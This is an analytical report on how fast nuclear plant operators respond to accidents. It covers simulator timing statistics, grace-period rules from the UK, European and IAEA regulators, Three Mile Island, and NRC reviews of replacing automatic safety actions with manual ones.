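The relief valve exercise can serve as an example. The median was 88.6 seconds. On the fitted curve, a quarter of teams would respond within 50.5 seconds and three quarters within 155.5. The middle half of a standard bell curve is 1.349 standard deviations wide, so

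σ = ln(155.5 / 50.5) / 1.349 = 0.834

The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median:

t₉₅ = 88.6 × e^(1.645 × 0.834) ≈ 349 seconds

This matches the table's figure of 350, which the researchers rounded up. The same curve gives a 7% chance of no response after five minutes, about 1% after ten and 0.09% after twenty.

There is little reason to trust the last of these figures. It amounts to one failure in about 1,100 attempts, but it comes from only 18 teams, none of which took longer than 262 seconds, so anything beyond that time is extrapolation. Beare and colleagues tested whether the times for each fault were consistent with a lognormal curve, and all ten sets passed. But with two dozen teams at most, such a test provides almost no evidence about one case in a thousand.

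The extrapolation is also sensitive to the spread. Across the events that Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky compared, the 95th percentile averaged five times the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.98. With that spread and the same median, the chance of no response after twenty minutes would be 0.4%, more than four times the earlier estimate.

A curve fitted to successful responses also can't predict how many crews will respond very late or never. Those crews may have misread the accident altogether, so they don't belong to the same population as crews who are merely slow.

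EPRI drew curves of this kind from its Operator Reliability Experiments, the simulator trials whose data the NRC staff had not seen. The method was labour-intensive, and according to *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology*, its developers later automated it. The automated version recorded temperatures, pressures, alarms and the time of each operator action. Observers noted how accurate and complete the actions were and reviewed the exercise with the crews afterwards. Unlike the Oak Ridge records, these cover the quality of a response as well as its speed.

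A related method, the human cognitive reliability (HCR) model, expresses the time available as a multiple of the median response time. An analyst with a reasonable estimate of the median can then apply a standard curve to a task that nobody has timed. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) tested the model against timings from a full-scale simulator and found that they agreed with its basic framework. It also criticised some aspects of the model, based partly on operators' views of how differently they behave in a simulator and in the plant.

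Doubling the median response time has the same effect as halving the time available. In the relief valve example, if the true median in a plant were 177 seconds, the chance of no response after ten minutes would be 7% instead of 1%. A sixfold error in the median, as the Oak Ridge comparison suggested for boiling water reactors, would make the result useless.

### Steam generator tube ruptures

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system and may escape to the atmosphere. The crew must work out which steam generator is damaged, isolate it, and then lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops.

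A steam generator tube broke at the Ginna plant in New York State in January 1982. The crew quickly isolated the damaged steam generator, about fifteen minutes after the break, but took more than an hour to shut off the emergency pumps that were feeding the leak. That was more than twice the thirty minutes in which safety analyses of the period commonly assumed operators would stop the leak. Any comparison between a real rupture and a licensing analysis therefore has to specify which action it is timing.

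Tube ruptures later became the main test case for human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes a benchmark at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Several teams of analysts, each using its own method, predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents. Licensed crews then worked through those accidents on Halden's research simulator, and independent experts compared the results with the predictions. The study covered nine operator actions in tube ruptures and four after a loss of feedwater.

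The predictions show how hard it is to estimate on paper the time required. *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) lists the estimates for isolating the damaged steam generator after a simple rupture, for which the study allowed 20 minutes. Among the analysts who gave a total, the lowest estimate was 13 minutes and the highest was 18 to 26 minutes. A crew that took 13 minutes would have seven to spare, while one that took 26 would miss the limit by six.

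The reactor doesn't necessarily trip at once after a tube rupture, and much of the disagreement was about whether the crew would trip it by hand or wait. One NRC team thought a crew might wait as long as 11 minutes, while a group from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute allowed five. The six-minute difference is nearly a third of the time available, and it is unrelated to how quickly operators read displays or turn switches.

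In a harder version, a steam pipe broke at the same time as the tube, and the radiation readings that would normally identify the damaged steam generator were missing. The time limit was 25 minutes. Two teams analysed this case with the SPAR-H method. The Idaho National Laboratory team estimated that the task would take 20 minutes after a delay of more than five minutes, concluded that there wasn't enough time, and put the probability of failure at 1. The NRC's team also thought time was limited, but rated the available time as nominal, the method's ordinary setting. The choice of method evidently mattered less here than what the analysts expected the crew to do.

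The analysts also disagreed about whether time was the chief cause of failure. The team from Électricité de France expected crews to run late mainly because they would feel no urgency, and regarded the 20-minute limit as arbitrary. If the team was right, a faster display would help very little, and training that explained why the limit mattered might help more.

The simulator experiments involved few crews. The experiment with these ruptures had 14, another at Halden had five, and one on a US plant's training simulator had four. These samples are large enough to show how crews go wrong but too small to reliably include the slowest ones. If one crew in twenty is very slow, a trial with four crews has an 81% chance of including none of them, a trial with 14 has a 49% chance, and a trial with 24, the number of teams in the Oak Ridge exercises, has a 29% chance. A small trial may therefore measure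 the average response time quite accurately but miss the slow responses that a designer should worry about.

### Speed and error

The Oak Ridge programme found no apparent relationship between crews' speed and accuracy, which suggests that the two need to be measured separately. By its end, the programme had covered 34 pressurised water reactor crews and 24 boiling water reactor crews. According to Krois and Haas, the operators left out about 5% of the actions researchers checked.

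Two later experiments, the first with 16 boiling water reactor crews and the second with 20 pressurised water reactor crews, scored whether crews completed each task correctly and kept the plant within limits, as well as how long they took. Crews with more experienced supervisors did not perform significantly better overall. In the first experiment, crews with less experienced supervisors tended to finish tasks sooner, which is another reason to be careful about treating speed as a sign of competence.

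Most omissions don't lead to an accident, even at a rate of 5%. Massaiu notes that operators corrected most errors on small tasks, alone or with colleagues' help, when they had enough time. This is probably the best argument for generous time margins. Extra minutes give a crew that has made a mistake time to notice it, though they do little for a crew that already understands the accident and is following the right procedure.

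Serious failures are so rare in simulators that researchers struggle to count them. Massaiu cites simulator studies from the late 1980s that recorded no significant deviations in 1,600 opportunities. At the failure rates the NRC staff assumed in 1982, that many attempts would produce about 16 failures if they came early in an accident, and one or two if they came later. If the attempts were comparable to the actions the staff had in mind, the early rate looks too high for simulator crews. It could still be right for frightened crews in a real accident.

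### Newer data and digital control rooms

The Oak Ridge crews used event-based procedures, so they had to recognise the accident before they could choose the right one. These procedures were brief reminders for people who already knew the plant. Crews now generally follow longer, symptom-based procedures, which require less initial diagnosis but take time to read. This change and the move to digital panels could shorten some responses and lengthen others, so there is no good reason to apply the 1982 times to a modern plant.

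Researchers now put more effort into recording the conditions in which crews work. The NRC's SACADA database collects results from plants' routine simulator training and records whether crews succeeded at each task and what the task demanded of them. An analyst assessing a new action can then look for past tasks with similar demands. Korea's HuREX database also draws on full-scale simulators.

This approach addresses a weakness of the older studies, which pooled times from situations that had little in common. But Massaiu points out that SACADA, and a similar system that Halden was developing with Électricité de France, left out timing information even though analysts still relied on it heavily. He used records from 23 crews in ten scenarios to show that such databases could also supply average times, the spread between crews, and how close each crew came to missing its time limit. These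 margins are especially useful because a crew that finishes with thirty seconds to spare counts as a success in a tally of failures, even though its time suggests that the next crew might not make it.

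## The thirty-minute grace period before operators are needed

Response times vary so much between crews and faults that a designer can't use simulator data to determine how soon after a fault a new plant may rely on its operators. Many regulators avoid the problem by setting a fixed grace period, usually thirty minutes, during which the plant must stay within its safety limits without help from the crew.

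### What a grace period measures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a grace period in its 2022 glossary as the time during which a plant maintains a safety function "with no necessity for action by personnel". The glossary gives a typical range of 20 minutes to 12 hours. Designers can provide this time by making equipment start automatically, using passive systems, or relying on material properties, such as a containment structure's capacity to absorb heat.

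Because the definition refers to a single safety function, a plant can have several grace periods in the same accident. Suppose a pipe breaks and the emergency pumps start automatically. If their tank holds enough water for 50 minutes and the containment building can absorb heat for six hours, the grace period is 50 minutes for cooling the fuel and six hours for containment, so someone has to act within 50 minutes.

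A grace period is how long the plant must stay safe without operator action, whereas a response time, such as the one from the US formula, is how long operators take to act. A thirty-minute rule therefore governs the size and automation of safety systems. It is not a forecast that operators will take thirty minutes, and they don't have to wait that long.

A grace period is also different from the time a plant can manage without outside help. In the European Utility Requirements, or EUR (2020), European power companies ask for new plants that can remove heat for seven days without off-site support. The plant's own staff may be working throughout those seven days, so they don't count as a grace period.

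### When the thirty minutes start

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) expects existing reactors to start their safety functions automatically or passively, so that operators don't have to start them within 30 minutes of the initiating event. According to the 2020 text that ONR quotes, an owner whose design needs an earlier action must justify it and support it with clear procedures that crews regularly practise on a full simulator. WENRA's members, which include the Finnish and German regulators, drew up these reference levels to bring their national rules closer together.

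The IAEA is less definite. In SSG-2, its guide to safety analysis, it tells analysts to allow a conservative length of time before crediting operators with diagnosing an accident and starting to respond. It gives 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 for field actions as examples, but the analyst still has to justify the times chosen for the particular reactor.

The IAEA's more general design requirements, SSR-2/1, specify only that the time between detection and the required action be "sufficiently long". They also require designers to assess how operators might make the accident worse by misdiagnosing it or operating the wrong equipment.

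Britain has two relevant principles. Under ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically and work without human intervention in fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. ESS.9 covers safety systems that eventually need human support. The owner must show that such a system can run unaided for long enough, which is approximately 30 minutes according to ONR's explanatory text. Unlike WENRA's rule, which applies only to reactors, these principles apply to all nuclear facilities.

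| Text | Control room actions | Field actions | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| WENRA reference levels, 2020 | 30 minutes | No separate figure | Initiating event |
| IAEA guide SSG-2 | 30 minutes, as an example | 60 minutes, as an example | Not stated with the figures |
| ONR principles, 2014 | About 30 minutes | No separate figure | Indication to the operators |
| ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, 2026 draft | About 30 minutes | No separate figure | The fault |
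| EUR, 2020 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | First significant signal |

The starting point of the grace period matters most when a fault develops for some time before triggering an alarm. Suppose a small leak begins at minute 0 but triggers no alarm until minute 12. Under WENRA's rule, the plant must stay safe without operator action until minute 30, so the crew may have only 18 minutes between the alarm and the first necessary action. Under the 2014 UK principles, the thirty minutes run from the alarm, so the plant must stay safe without operator action until minute 42. If the alarm sounds as soon as the leak begins, the two rules give the same result.

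The UK rule is slightly confusing about when the grace period starts. In the explanatory text, it starts when safety system initiation begins, but under ONR's guide, inspectors should model the operators' response from the moment the control room shows that a safety system is needed. The second reading makes more sense, since operators can't diagnose a fault they don't know about.

The 2026 draft merges ESS.8 and ESS.9 into a single principle, EDS.11, under which the period of about 30 minutes starts "from the fault, unless appropriately justified". If ONR adopts this wording, the crew facing the silent leak could lose 12 minutes of protected time. The change would bring the UK rule closer to WENRA's, but it isn't clear that ONR intends to shorten the time for diagnosis. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) describes combining specialised principles to reduce duplication but does not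 discuss when the 30 minutes start.

The consultation closed on 18 September. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date for the final principles.

### How to apply the UK rule

In its guide to the 2014 principles, ONR breaks the operators' response into a series of times. Indication comes at T1. At Tp, the operators have detected the problem, diagnosed it and planned a response. The analyst may normally assume that they start to act at T2, and they finish at Tc. T3 is the last effective moment. The calculation is then

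T2 = the later of (T1 + 30 minutes) and Tp

Tc = T2 + time to carry out the action

and the action passes only if Tc comes before T3.

Thirty minutes is therefore a minimum. If analysis shows that the crew need 40 minutes to understand the accident, T2 moves to 40 minutes after the alarm. If they need 8 minutes, T2 stays at 30, and the remaining 22 minutes are margin. ONR expects inspectors to judge whether this margin is large enough for the uncertainty in the estimate. It also recommends checking whether a small delay could lead to a much worse outcome.

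The principles contain no separate figure for field actions. When the control room directs one, the owner adds the time for the remaining steps to the thirty minutes for diagnosis. If it takes 3 minutes to brief a colleague, 12 minutes for the colleague to reach a valve and 5 minutes to open it, the owner can count the valve as open 50 minutes after the alarm. ONR accepts that designers may start from the IAEA's 60 minutes early in a project, but warns that a realistic estimate may be longer.

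The thirty minutes apply once, at the beginning of the accident. When new information arrives later, the owner has to show that the crew have enough time for the next task, but not another thirty minutes. In the earlier water tank example, suppose a medium-sized break makes the pumps draw 12 tonnes a minute. The 1,200-tonne tank lasts 100 minutes, and the low-level alarm sounds at minute 80. The valves take a minute to move, so the crew have 19 minutes to switch to recirculation. This is acceptable if the owner can show that the crew would reliably make the switch in that time.

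This is reasonable for a task that the crew have expected for over an hour. It is less reasonable if a second, unrelated fault appears at minute 80, because the crew may be as confused by it as they were by the first. The owner would still have to allow time for diagnosis, but that time could be shorter than thirty minutes.

The rule is also limited to design basis accidents. ONR accepts best estimates in probabilistic safety analysis, so an analyst who expects a crew to respond in ten minutes can use that figure. Severe accident analysis also uses best estimates, but ONR wants inspectors to treat early operator actions with considerable caution. Operators' only direct experience of severe accidents comes from emergency exercises and perhaps a few sessions on simulators with limited models.

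European utilities set a longer grace period for containment in a severe accident. EUR calls for a containment system that can withstand the accident for 12 hours without operator action and encourages designers to aim for 24. The period starts at the beginning of the severe accident, not at the fault that led to it.

### What operators may do in the first thirty minutes

During the grace period, operators may still start a safety system early or try to restore a failed one, but the safety case can't rely on these actions. They may also act for commercial reasons, provided the owner has shown that their actions can't counteract a safety system that is working correctly. WENRA also requires that the protection system not prevent operators from taking correct actions in a design basis accident.

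The main restriction is that operators may not defeat a correctly working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. ONR expects the design to enforce this during the thirty minutes. An instruction not to touch the controls would be weaker protection, because operators who misread an accident may believe the instruction doesn't apply.

This restriction makes the operators depend on the protection signal, which could be wrong. A faulty sensor might trigger emergency cooling when the plant doesn't need it, and the crew could not stop the pumps. Under the draft principles in ONR, designers should therefore minimise false starts and provide a direct display showing whether a demand has arisen and whether the safety system has responded fully and correctly.

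An automatic action can make an accident worse even when the signal that started it is correct. In a steam generator tube rupture like the one at Ginna, low pressure starts the emergency pumps, which keep pushing water through the leak until the crew stop them. A designer who prevents the crew from stopping the pumps for thirty minutes must show that the plant can tolerate the larger leak. How well the ban on interference works therefore depends on the designer's choice of signals and of the conditions that release the controls.

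### The case for a grace period

The argument for the rule depends on three premises: operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, automatic systems are more reliable at that stage, and waiting for the operators does little harm if the systems are large enough.

ONR explicitly bases the thirty-minute rule on the premise that operators are more likely to make mistakes in the first minutes of an event. They may be under stress and facing a large number of alarms before they understand what has happened. With more time, they can make a more considered decision.

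This premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. The NRC staff's 1982 failure rates reflect the same belief rather than measurements, and the Oak Ridge teams responded very quickly to fuel damage, which set off unmistakable alarms. It is probably truer of accidents that are hard to recognise than of accidents in general.

The premise that automation is more reliable is easier to accept for simple tasks, such as starting a pump when pressure falls below a set value. But if a regulator rules out credit for early operator action, the safety analysis depends entirely on automation during that time. ONR points out that extra copies of the same system protect against independent failures but not against a shared design or software error. For the most important functions, designers may need a second automatic system that works differently.

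How much harm a delay does depends on the plant's design. A tank that empties in ten minutes makes a thirty-minute delay disastrous unless something refills it automatically. The rule therefore requires the designer to provide a large enough tank or automate the next step. The premise that delay does little harm holds partly because designers pay to make it true.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a good test of these premises because operators intervened early and made the accident much worse. The main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped within about ten seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and the system began to lose water.

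About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps. Less than three minutes later, the operators had shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the others. They had seen the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and concluded that the system was filling up. They had been trained to avoid filling it completely. In fact, water was escaping through the valve at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing more water towards it.

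The crew did not stop the leak until about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began. By then the core was overheating, and about half of it eventually melted. President Carter's commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on during the early stages.

This supports the premise that early decisions are especially prone to error. The operators made their most damaging mistake within five minutes, while dealing with dozens of alarms. But they needed better information as well as more time. They misunderstood the accident for over two hours, during which they also switched off the main coolant pumps. A control panel light misled them because it showed only that the relief valve had been signaled to close, not that it had closed.

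The injection pumps started automatically when they should have and could have kept the core covered. The emergency feedwater pumps also started automatically, but they delivered no water to the steam generators because someone had left two valves closed before the accident. An operator opened the valves about eight minutes after the accident began. A rule that kept operators away from all controls for thirty minutes would have prevented this correction.

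For the injection pumps, the accident strongly supports the case for waiting, because delay would have done little harm. If the crew had left them running, the system might have filled with water and discharged more of it through the relief valve, but the core would have stayed covered.

A thirty-minute grace period would not by itself have prevented the accident, though. The injection pumps were already running without the operators' help, and the problem was that the operators cut them back. The ban on defeating a working safety system is more relevant. Pressure was still low when the operators reduced the flow, so a control system that enforced this ban would have kept the pumps running.

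It's less clear what would have happened after thirty minutes. The crew still didn't know about the open valve, so they might have cut the flow as soon as the controls allowed it. They would at least have had more water in the system and another half hour to notice that the pressure and water level made no sense together. Locking the controls until the protection signal ended would have been safer than releasing them at a fixed time.

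### Is thirty minutes arbitrary?

These arguments support a delay, but they would support twenty or forty-five minutes almost as well as thirty. ONR acknowledges that the thirty-minute figure "is not based on a systematic analysis" of how long operators need to prepare a response. It describes the figure as a design principle intended to ensure that safety systems are large enough and to reduce reliance on early operator action.

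ONR defends the fixed thirty minutes by arguing that a measured time would apply only to one accident at one plant, since it would depend on the plant's design, how it runs and the support operators receive. Designers have to choose tank sizes and the number of automatic functions long before anyone can time a crew, so a round number known in advance is more useful to them than an exact one that arrives after construction. Later analysis can lengthen the grace period if it shows that the crew need more than thirty minutes.

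This is a good argument for having a fixed number, but not for choosing thirty minutes. It also makes the rule hard to correct. The NRC's advisers could reject the minimum times in the US standard because nobody had shown them the supporting data. The UK figure is not presented as based on data, so a simulator study could show only that it is generous or tight for a particular accident, not that it is wrong.

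Some evidence suggests that a thirty-minute grace period isn't far too long. Scaling the Oak Ridge simulator times to match plant records gave an estimate of 35 minutes for a slow response to a stuck relief valve, slightly more than the UK minimum. That scaling is rough, and at Three Mile Island the misleading light made the stuck valve much harder to diagnose. Still, a designer who considers thirty minutes excessive would have to explain why such a case can't happen again.

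### Is thirty minutes too conservative?

Lee and colleagues made the opposite complaint about Korean safety analyses, arguing that thirty minutes is needlessly long for many faults. The extra delay is only an assumption in the analysis, because a real crew can respond sooner. But it could lead an owner to buy equipment or accept operating limits that don't make the plant much safer.

Each added automatic function needs sensors, maintenance and tests, and it can start at the wrong time. If a task is easy and its alarm unmistakable, a new automatic system might add more risk than it removes. A regulator who applied the thirty-minute rule without exception could not account for this.

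ONR allows exceptions. It accepts that the period may be of limited value at facilities with simpler systems or fewer possible faults, but the owner has to explain why. ONR gives the example of a crane driver responding to an alarm. The driver is already concentrating on the load, there are few possible faults, and the right response is always to stop the crane, so the owner could reasonably claim a response time much shorter than thirty minutes. At a chemical plant, the right response to some faults may be to evacuate, and ONR accepts shorter times there too if the owner has analysed how long evacuation takes.

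These exceptions are sensible because they depend on the task. A crew that must choose among several procedures needs more time to decide than a driver with one obvious action, even if both can reach the right control in seconds.

For power reactors, the rule is stricter for new designs than for existing plants. ONR strongly expects a new design to meet it as far as is reasonably practicable. If an existing plant doesn't meet it, inspectors judge each early action on its merits, and the owner must show that the crew have enough time and that automation isn't reasonably practicable. This approach allows for how expensive and disruptive it can be to replace a safety system in an old plant, but it also means that an old plant may rely on an action that ONR would not normally accept in a new one.

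### One accident under two rules

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A rare accident, which the US standard would class as a limiting fault, begins at minute 0, and the alarm sounds at minute 1. The crew must start a backup cooling system by minute 34, which takes four manipulations of one minute each.

| Step | US 1994 formula | UK 2014 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
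| Time allowed for diagnosis | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fixed allowance for action | 5 minutes | None |
| Four manipulations | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Action complete | Minute 30 | Minute 35 |
| Last effective moment | Minute 34 | Minute 34 |
| Result | Passes with 4 minutes to spare | Fails by 1 minute |

The UK column assumes that analysis shows the crew would be ready to act within thirty minutes of the alarm. If the crew needed longer, the action would overrun the available time by even more.

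Suppose that crews on the plant's simulator are ready after ten minutes and finish at minute 15, which is 19 minutes before the last effective moment. The designer could fairly complain that the UK rule rejects this action. But if crews took three times as long to get ready in a real accident, they would begin at minute 31 and finish at minute 35, too late for the action to work. That threefold increase is only about half the difference that the Oak Ridge programme reported for boiling water reactor operators.

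The designer of a new UK plant would normally have to automate some of the work or change the plant. Automating two of the four manipulations would let the crew finish at minute 33, one minute before the limit. A larger water supply that moved the limit to minute 40 would leave a margin of five minutes. An earlier alarm would help very little, because even with an alarm at minute 0 the crew would finish at minute 34, leaving no margin. Automating the whole task would remove the need to credit the crew.

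Under the draft UK wording, the thirty minutes would run from the fault, so the analyst could assume that the crew started at minute 30 and finished at minute 34, exactly at the limit. The action would still have no margin, but saving even one minute would allow it to pass.

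## Replacing an automatic action with a manual one

When a manual action in a new design fails a time test, the designer can automate it. Owners of working plants are sometimes tempted to replace an automatic action with a manual one, because when an automatic system proves too weak, an extra instruction for the operators is usually much cheaper than new equipment. In the United States, the owner must then decide whether the change needs the NRC's prior approval.

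In October 1997 the NRC warned reactor owners in Information Notice 97-78 that more of them were making such changes badly. Plants had credited operators in place of automatic equipment or changed the response times in their licensing documents, often without properly considering how people would perform.

### Prairie Island and Salem

The Prairie Island plant in Minnesota had an emergency intake line meant to supply river water to its cooling pumps after an earthquake. In June 1995 the owner realised that nobody had verified the line's flow at low river levels. According to the NRC, a test that November showed that the line fell short of its design flow even at normal river levels.

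The owner decided that operators would shut off cooling water to nonessential equipment after an earthquake, so that the reduced flow would be enough for the essential equipment. It assumed they would have time to do this because the ordinary intake canal, which had not been built to withstand earthquakes, would remain usable for at least an hour and the river would not fall to its low level in that time.

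The NRC objected to both parts of this plan. The plant's safety analysis had never covered this use of the canal, and the operators could make errors that nobody had analysed, such as forgetting to isolate a load or isolating the wrong one. The agency took escalated enforcement action against the owner.

The weakest part of the plan was the assumption that operators would have an hour, which depended on the canal surviving the earthquake. Their task was probably less of a concern, since an hour is generous for isolating some cooling loads. A simulator trial could have shown that crews needed only ten minutes, but it could not have tested whether the canal would hold long enough to give them that time.

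At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the dispute was over switching the emergency pumps from their storage tank to recirculation. The NRC had approved a semi-automatic arrangement in which some valves moved automatically and operators performed more than ten manual actions after the tank's low-level alarm. In March 1996 the owner rewrote the emergency procedures so extensively that the NRC considered them a new design. Operators had to respond faster, and in some cases water would briefly stop flowing to the core.

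The owner assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small pipe break. In the most difficult case, an automatic valve between the tank and the pumps would fail to close, and the crew would have to take extra steps. The plant's simulator couldn't model that failure, so the owner timed its crews without those steps. The owner's analysis also left out credible operator errors. The NRC concluded in April 1997 that the owner didn't have enough evidence for the shorter time.

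As a rough check, the formula in the 1994 US standard gives at least 12 minutes for eleven manipulations, even in the most frequent class of accident and with no time allowed for diagnosis. By this estimate, the approved sequence would not have fitted into 11.3 minutes. The 1996 procedure may have had fewer steps, and owners may use measured times instead of the formula, but the measurements at Salem omitted the most important case.

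### What the NRC examines

The NRC listed nine topics that its reviews of such changes typically cover:

1. the specific actions the operators must take
2. harsh conditions they may meet, such as heat or radiation
3. the routes they take to the equipment and back
4. the written procedures
5. training and any special qualifications
6. extra people or equipment they need
7. the instruments that show the action is necessary and confirm that it has worked
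8. whether they can recover from credible errors, and how long recovery would take
9. how much the action matters to the plant's overall risk

Salem's analysis failed mainly on the eighth topic. A crew that makes no mistakes might finish comfortably within 11.3 minutes, but the owner couldn't say how much of that time would remain after a mistake.

The NRC was stricter about using operators to compensate for broken automatic equipment. Under its guidance at the time, an owner shouldn't declare equipment fit for service by substituting manual action for the automatic protection of a safety limit. Operators could still bring the plant to a safe condition. The staff expected few such substitutions to pass, and those that did to last only until the owner repaired the equipment.

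Extra manual steps did not always cause difficulty. The NRC allowed one plant owner to add manual steps to the post-accident sampling system because the system had no direct role in controlling the accident and operators could obtain samples in other ways.

### The change-control rule

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59, determines who may approve a change. It requires each change to be compared with the final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and its response to accidents.

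In 1997 a plant owner needed NRC approval before making a change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". Such a change could still be acceptable, but the NRC had to review it first. Any possible increase in the probability or consequences of an accident was enough to require a review.

The NRC staff proposed deleting the phrase and permitting minimal increases (NRC, 1999), and the agency published a final rule in October 1999. While drafting the rule, the staff also added two criteria, one on the limits for the barriers that hold radioactive material and one on the methods used in the safety analysis. The current version, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, has eight criteria. If a proposal meets any of them, the owner must first obtain a licence amendment.

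| An owner needed approval in 1997 if a change could cause | An owner needs approval now if a change would cause |
|---|---|
| Any increase in the probability of an accident or equipment malfunction | More than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction |
| Any increase in the consequences of either | More than a minimal increase in the consequences of either |
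| A new type of accident or malfunction | A new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result |
| A smaller margin of safety, as defined in the basis for the plant's technical specifications | A design limit for a barrier, such as the metal tubes around the fuel, to be exceeded or altered |
| No separate test | A departure from the analysis methods in the safety analysis report |

The current rule includes "assumed operator actions and response times" among the procedures it covers. An owner who cuts an assumed response time from 20 minutes to 12 must therefore evaluate the change, even if the equipment stays the same. The Salem revision would probably still need approval today, because interrupting the flow to the core looks like a malfunction with a different result. Prairie Island is also likely to need approval, because the loss of an unprotected canal could leave the pumps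 without enough water.

One weakness of the rule is that the owner makes the first judgement about whether a change needs NRC review. The owner must keep a written evaluation but need only send the NRC a summary within 24 months. At Salem, about a year passed between the new procedures and the NRC's finding that they needed review. An inspector may find an error sooner, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

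In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening the rule. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), owners could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some analysis methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking the new methods.

How an owner measures the increase could determine whether a change to manual action counts as minimal. Suppose a plant needs a safety action once in 10,000 years, and the owner replaces an automatic control with an operator. On the failure rates that NRC staff assumed in 1982, the chance of failure when the action is needed would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The owner could hardly call that hundredfold increase minimal, but could describe the change that way if it were measured as added failures over time, which come to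 about one per million years of operation.

The second measure is more relevant to public risk, so there is a reasonable case for allowing it. But its accuracy depends on the estimate of how often operators fail, and simulator studies include too few crews to establish that rate for rare accidents. If operators failed once in ten attempts, the change would add about ten failures per million years.

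The proposal had not taken effect by early October 2026. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told POWER that the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the first major reactor rule completed under the same presidential order was a different one, on reusing government test data.

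### Manual actions in under thirty minutes

US safety analyses already credit many early manual actions. An industry white paper, reproduced with NRC staff comments in NRC (2008), gives the examples below. Only the boron dilution figure comes from NRC guidance (the Standard Review Plan, according to the white paper). The others are the industry's account of what plant licences allow.

| Situation | Manual action | Time | Origin of the figure |
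|---|---|---|---|
| Boron dilution during shutdown | Stop the dilution | 15 minutes from the alarm to the loss of shutdown margin | NRC guidance, cited by industry |
| Steam generator tube rupture | Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | Typically under 30 minutes | Industry |
| Loss of coolant | Switch to recirculation | About 30 minutes, depending on the plant and the break | Industry |
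| Loss of coolant | Keep injection pumps from exceeding their safe flow | Under 15 minutes | Industry |
| Coolant too close to boiling | Trip the main coolant pumps | Under 15 minutes | Industry |
| Coolant too close to boiling | Control emergency feedwater by hand | Under 30 minutes | Industry |
| Emergency cooling starts by mistake at power | Stop it, or make a suitable relief valve available | A few minutes, possibly under 10 | Industry |
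| Some failures of the automatic trip | Trip the reactor by hand | Under 15 minutes | Industry |
| Break in a high-energy pipe | Start emergency feedwater | Under 15 minutes | Industry |
| Break in a steam or feedwater pipe | Isolate the affected steam generator and trip the reactor | Under 15 minutes | Industry |
| Excess pressure in a cold reactor system | Not specified | Under 15 minutes | Industry |

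Boron dilution is a hazard because boron dissolved in the coolant absorbs neutrons. If plain water enters the system, it lowers the boron concentration, and the chain reaction could eventually restart.

The boron figure is also the only one with a clear start and end. NRC reviewers repeatedly asked whether the other times ran from the accident or from the alarm. They also asked whether the times were the minimum a plant must give its operators or the maximum operators may take.

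Without those answers, the list shows that early manual actions are common but not how demanding they are. An action credited at 14 minutes is easy to defend if the plant can tolerate a delay of 40 minutes, but much harder to defend if the limit is 15 minutes. The entry for tube ruptures covers only the beginning of the crew's work. The white paper says that the later steps, including shutting off the emergency pumps, happen "in minutes", but the crew at Ginna took more than an hour to shut off the pumps.

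### How a review proceeds today

The NRC now begins its review of a new manual action by assessing the action's importance to risk. *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764; Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues, 2007) sets out the agency's method. An earlier NRC report, *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions*, had already divided actions into three risk regions.

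The first step is risk screening, in which the reviewers estimate how much the proposed change, and the human actions it affects, would matter to the plant's risk. The NRC then gives high-risk actions a detailed human factors review, medium-risk actions a less detailed one, and low-risk actions a minimal review or none.

The screening saves effort on changes like the extra sampling steps, but it relies partly on estimates of human error that the later review should test. An owner who underestimates how often crews will fail may therefore get a less thorough review. Reviewers can reduce this danger by checking whether the action would still rank as low-risk if crews failed much more often than the owner expects.

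The second step in the Standard Review Plan's human factors chapter is task analysis. The owner works out what the crew must notice, decide and do, and estimates how long each part will take. For Salem, this step should have revealed the extra work after the valve failed, because the emergency procedures already contained instructions for it.

Third, the owner adds a time margin for recovering from an error. If recovery at Salem took three minutes, a crew would have had to finish in less than 8.3 minutes to stay within the 11.3 available. That leaves about 45 seconds for each of eleven manual actions, including any time spent reading procedures.

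The fourth step is validation with real crews. NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005) quotes NUREG-1764's guidance that a walk-through should include complications likely to affect the crew. It also quotes NUREG-0711, the NRC's general model for human factors programmes, which calls for performance tests on a simulator or another suitable representation of the plant. The Salem trials would fail this step because neither the simulator nor the crew evaluations included the valve failure.

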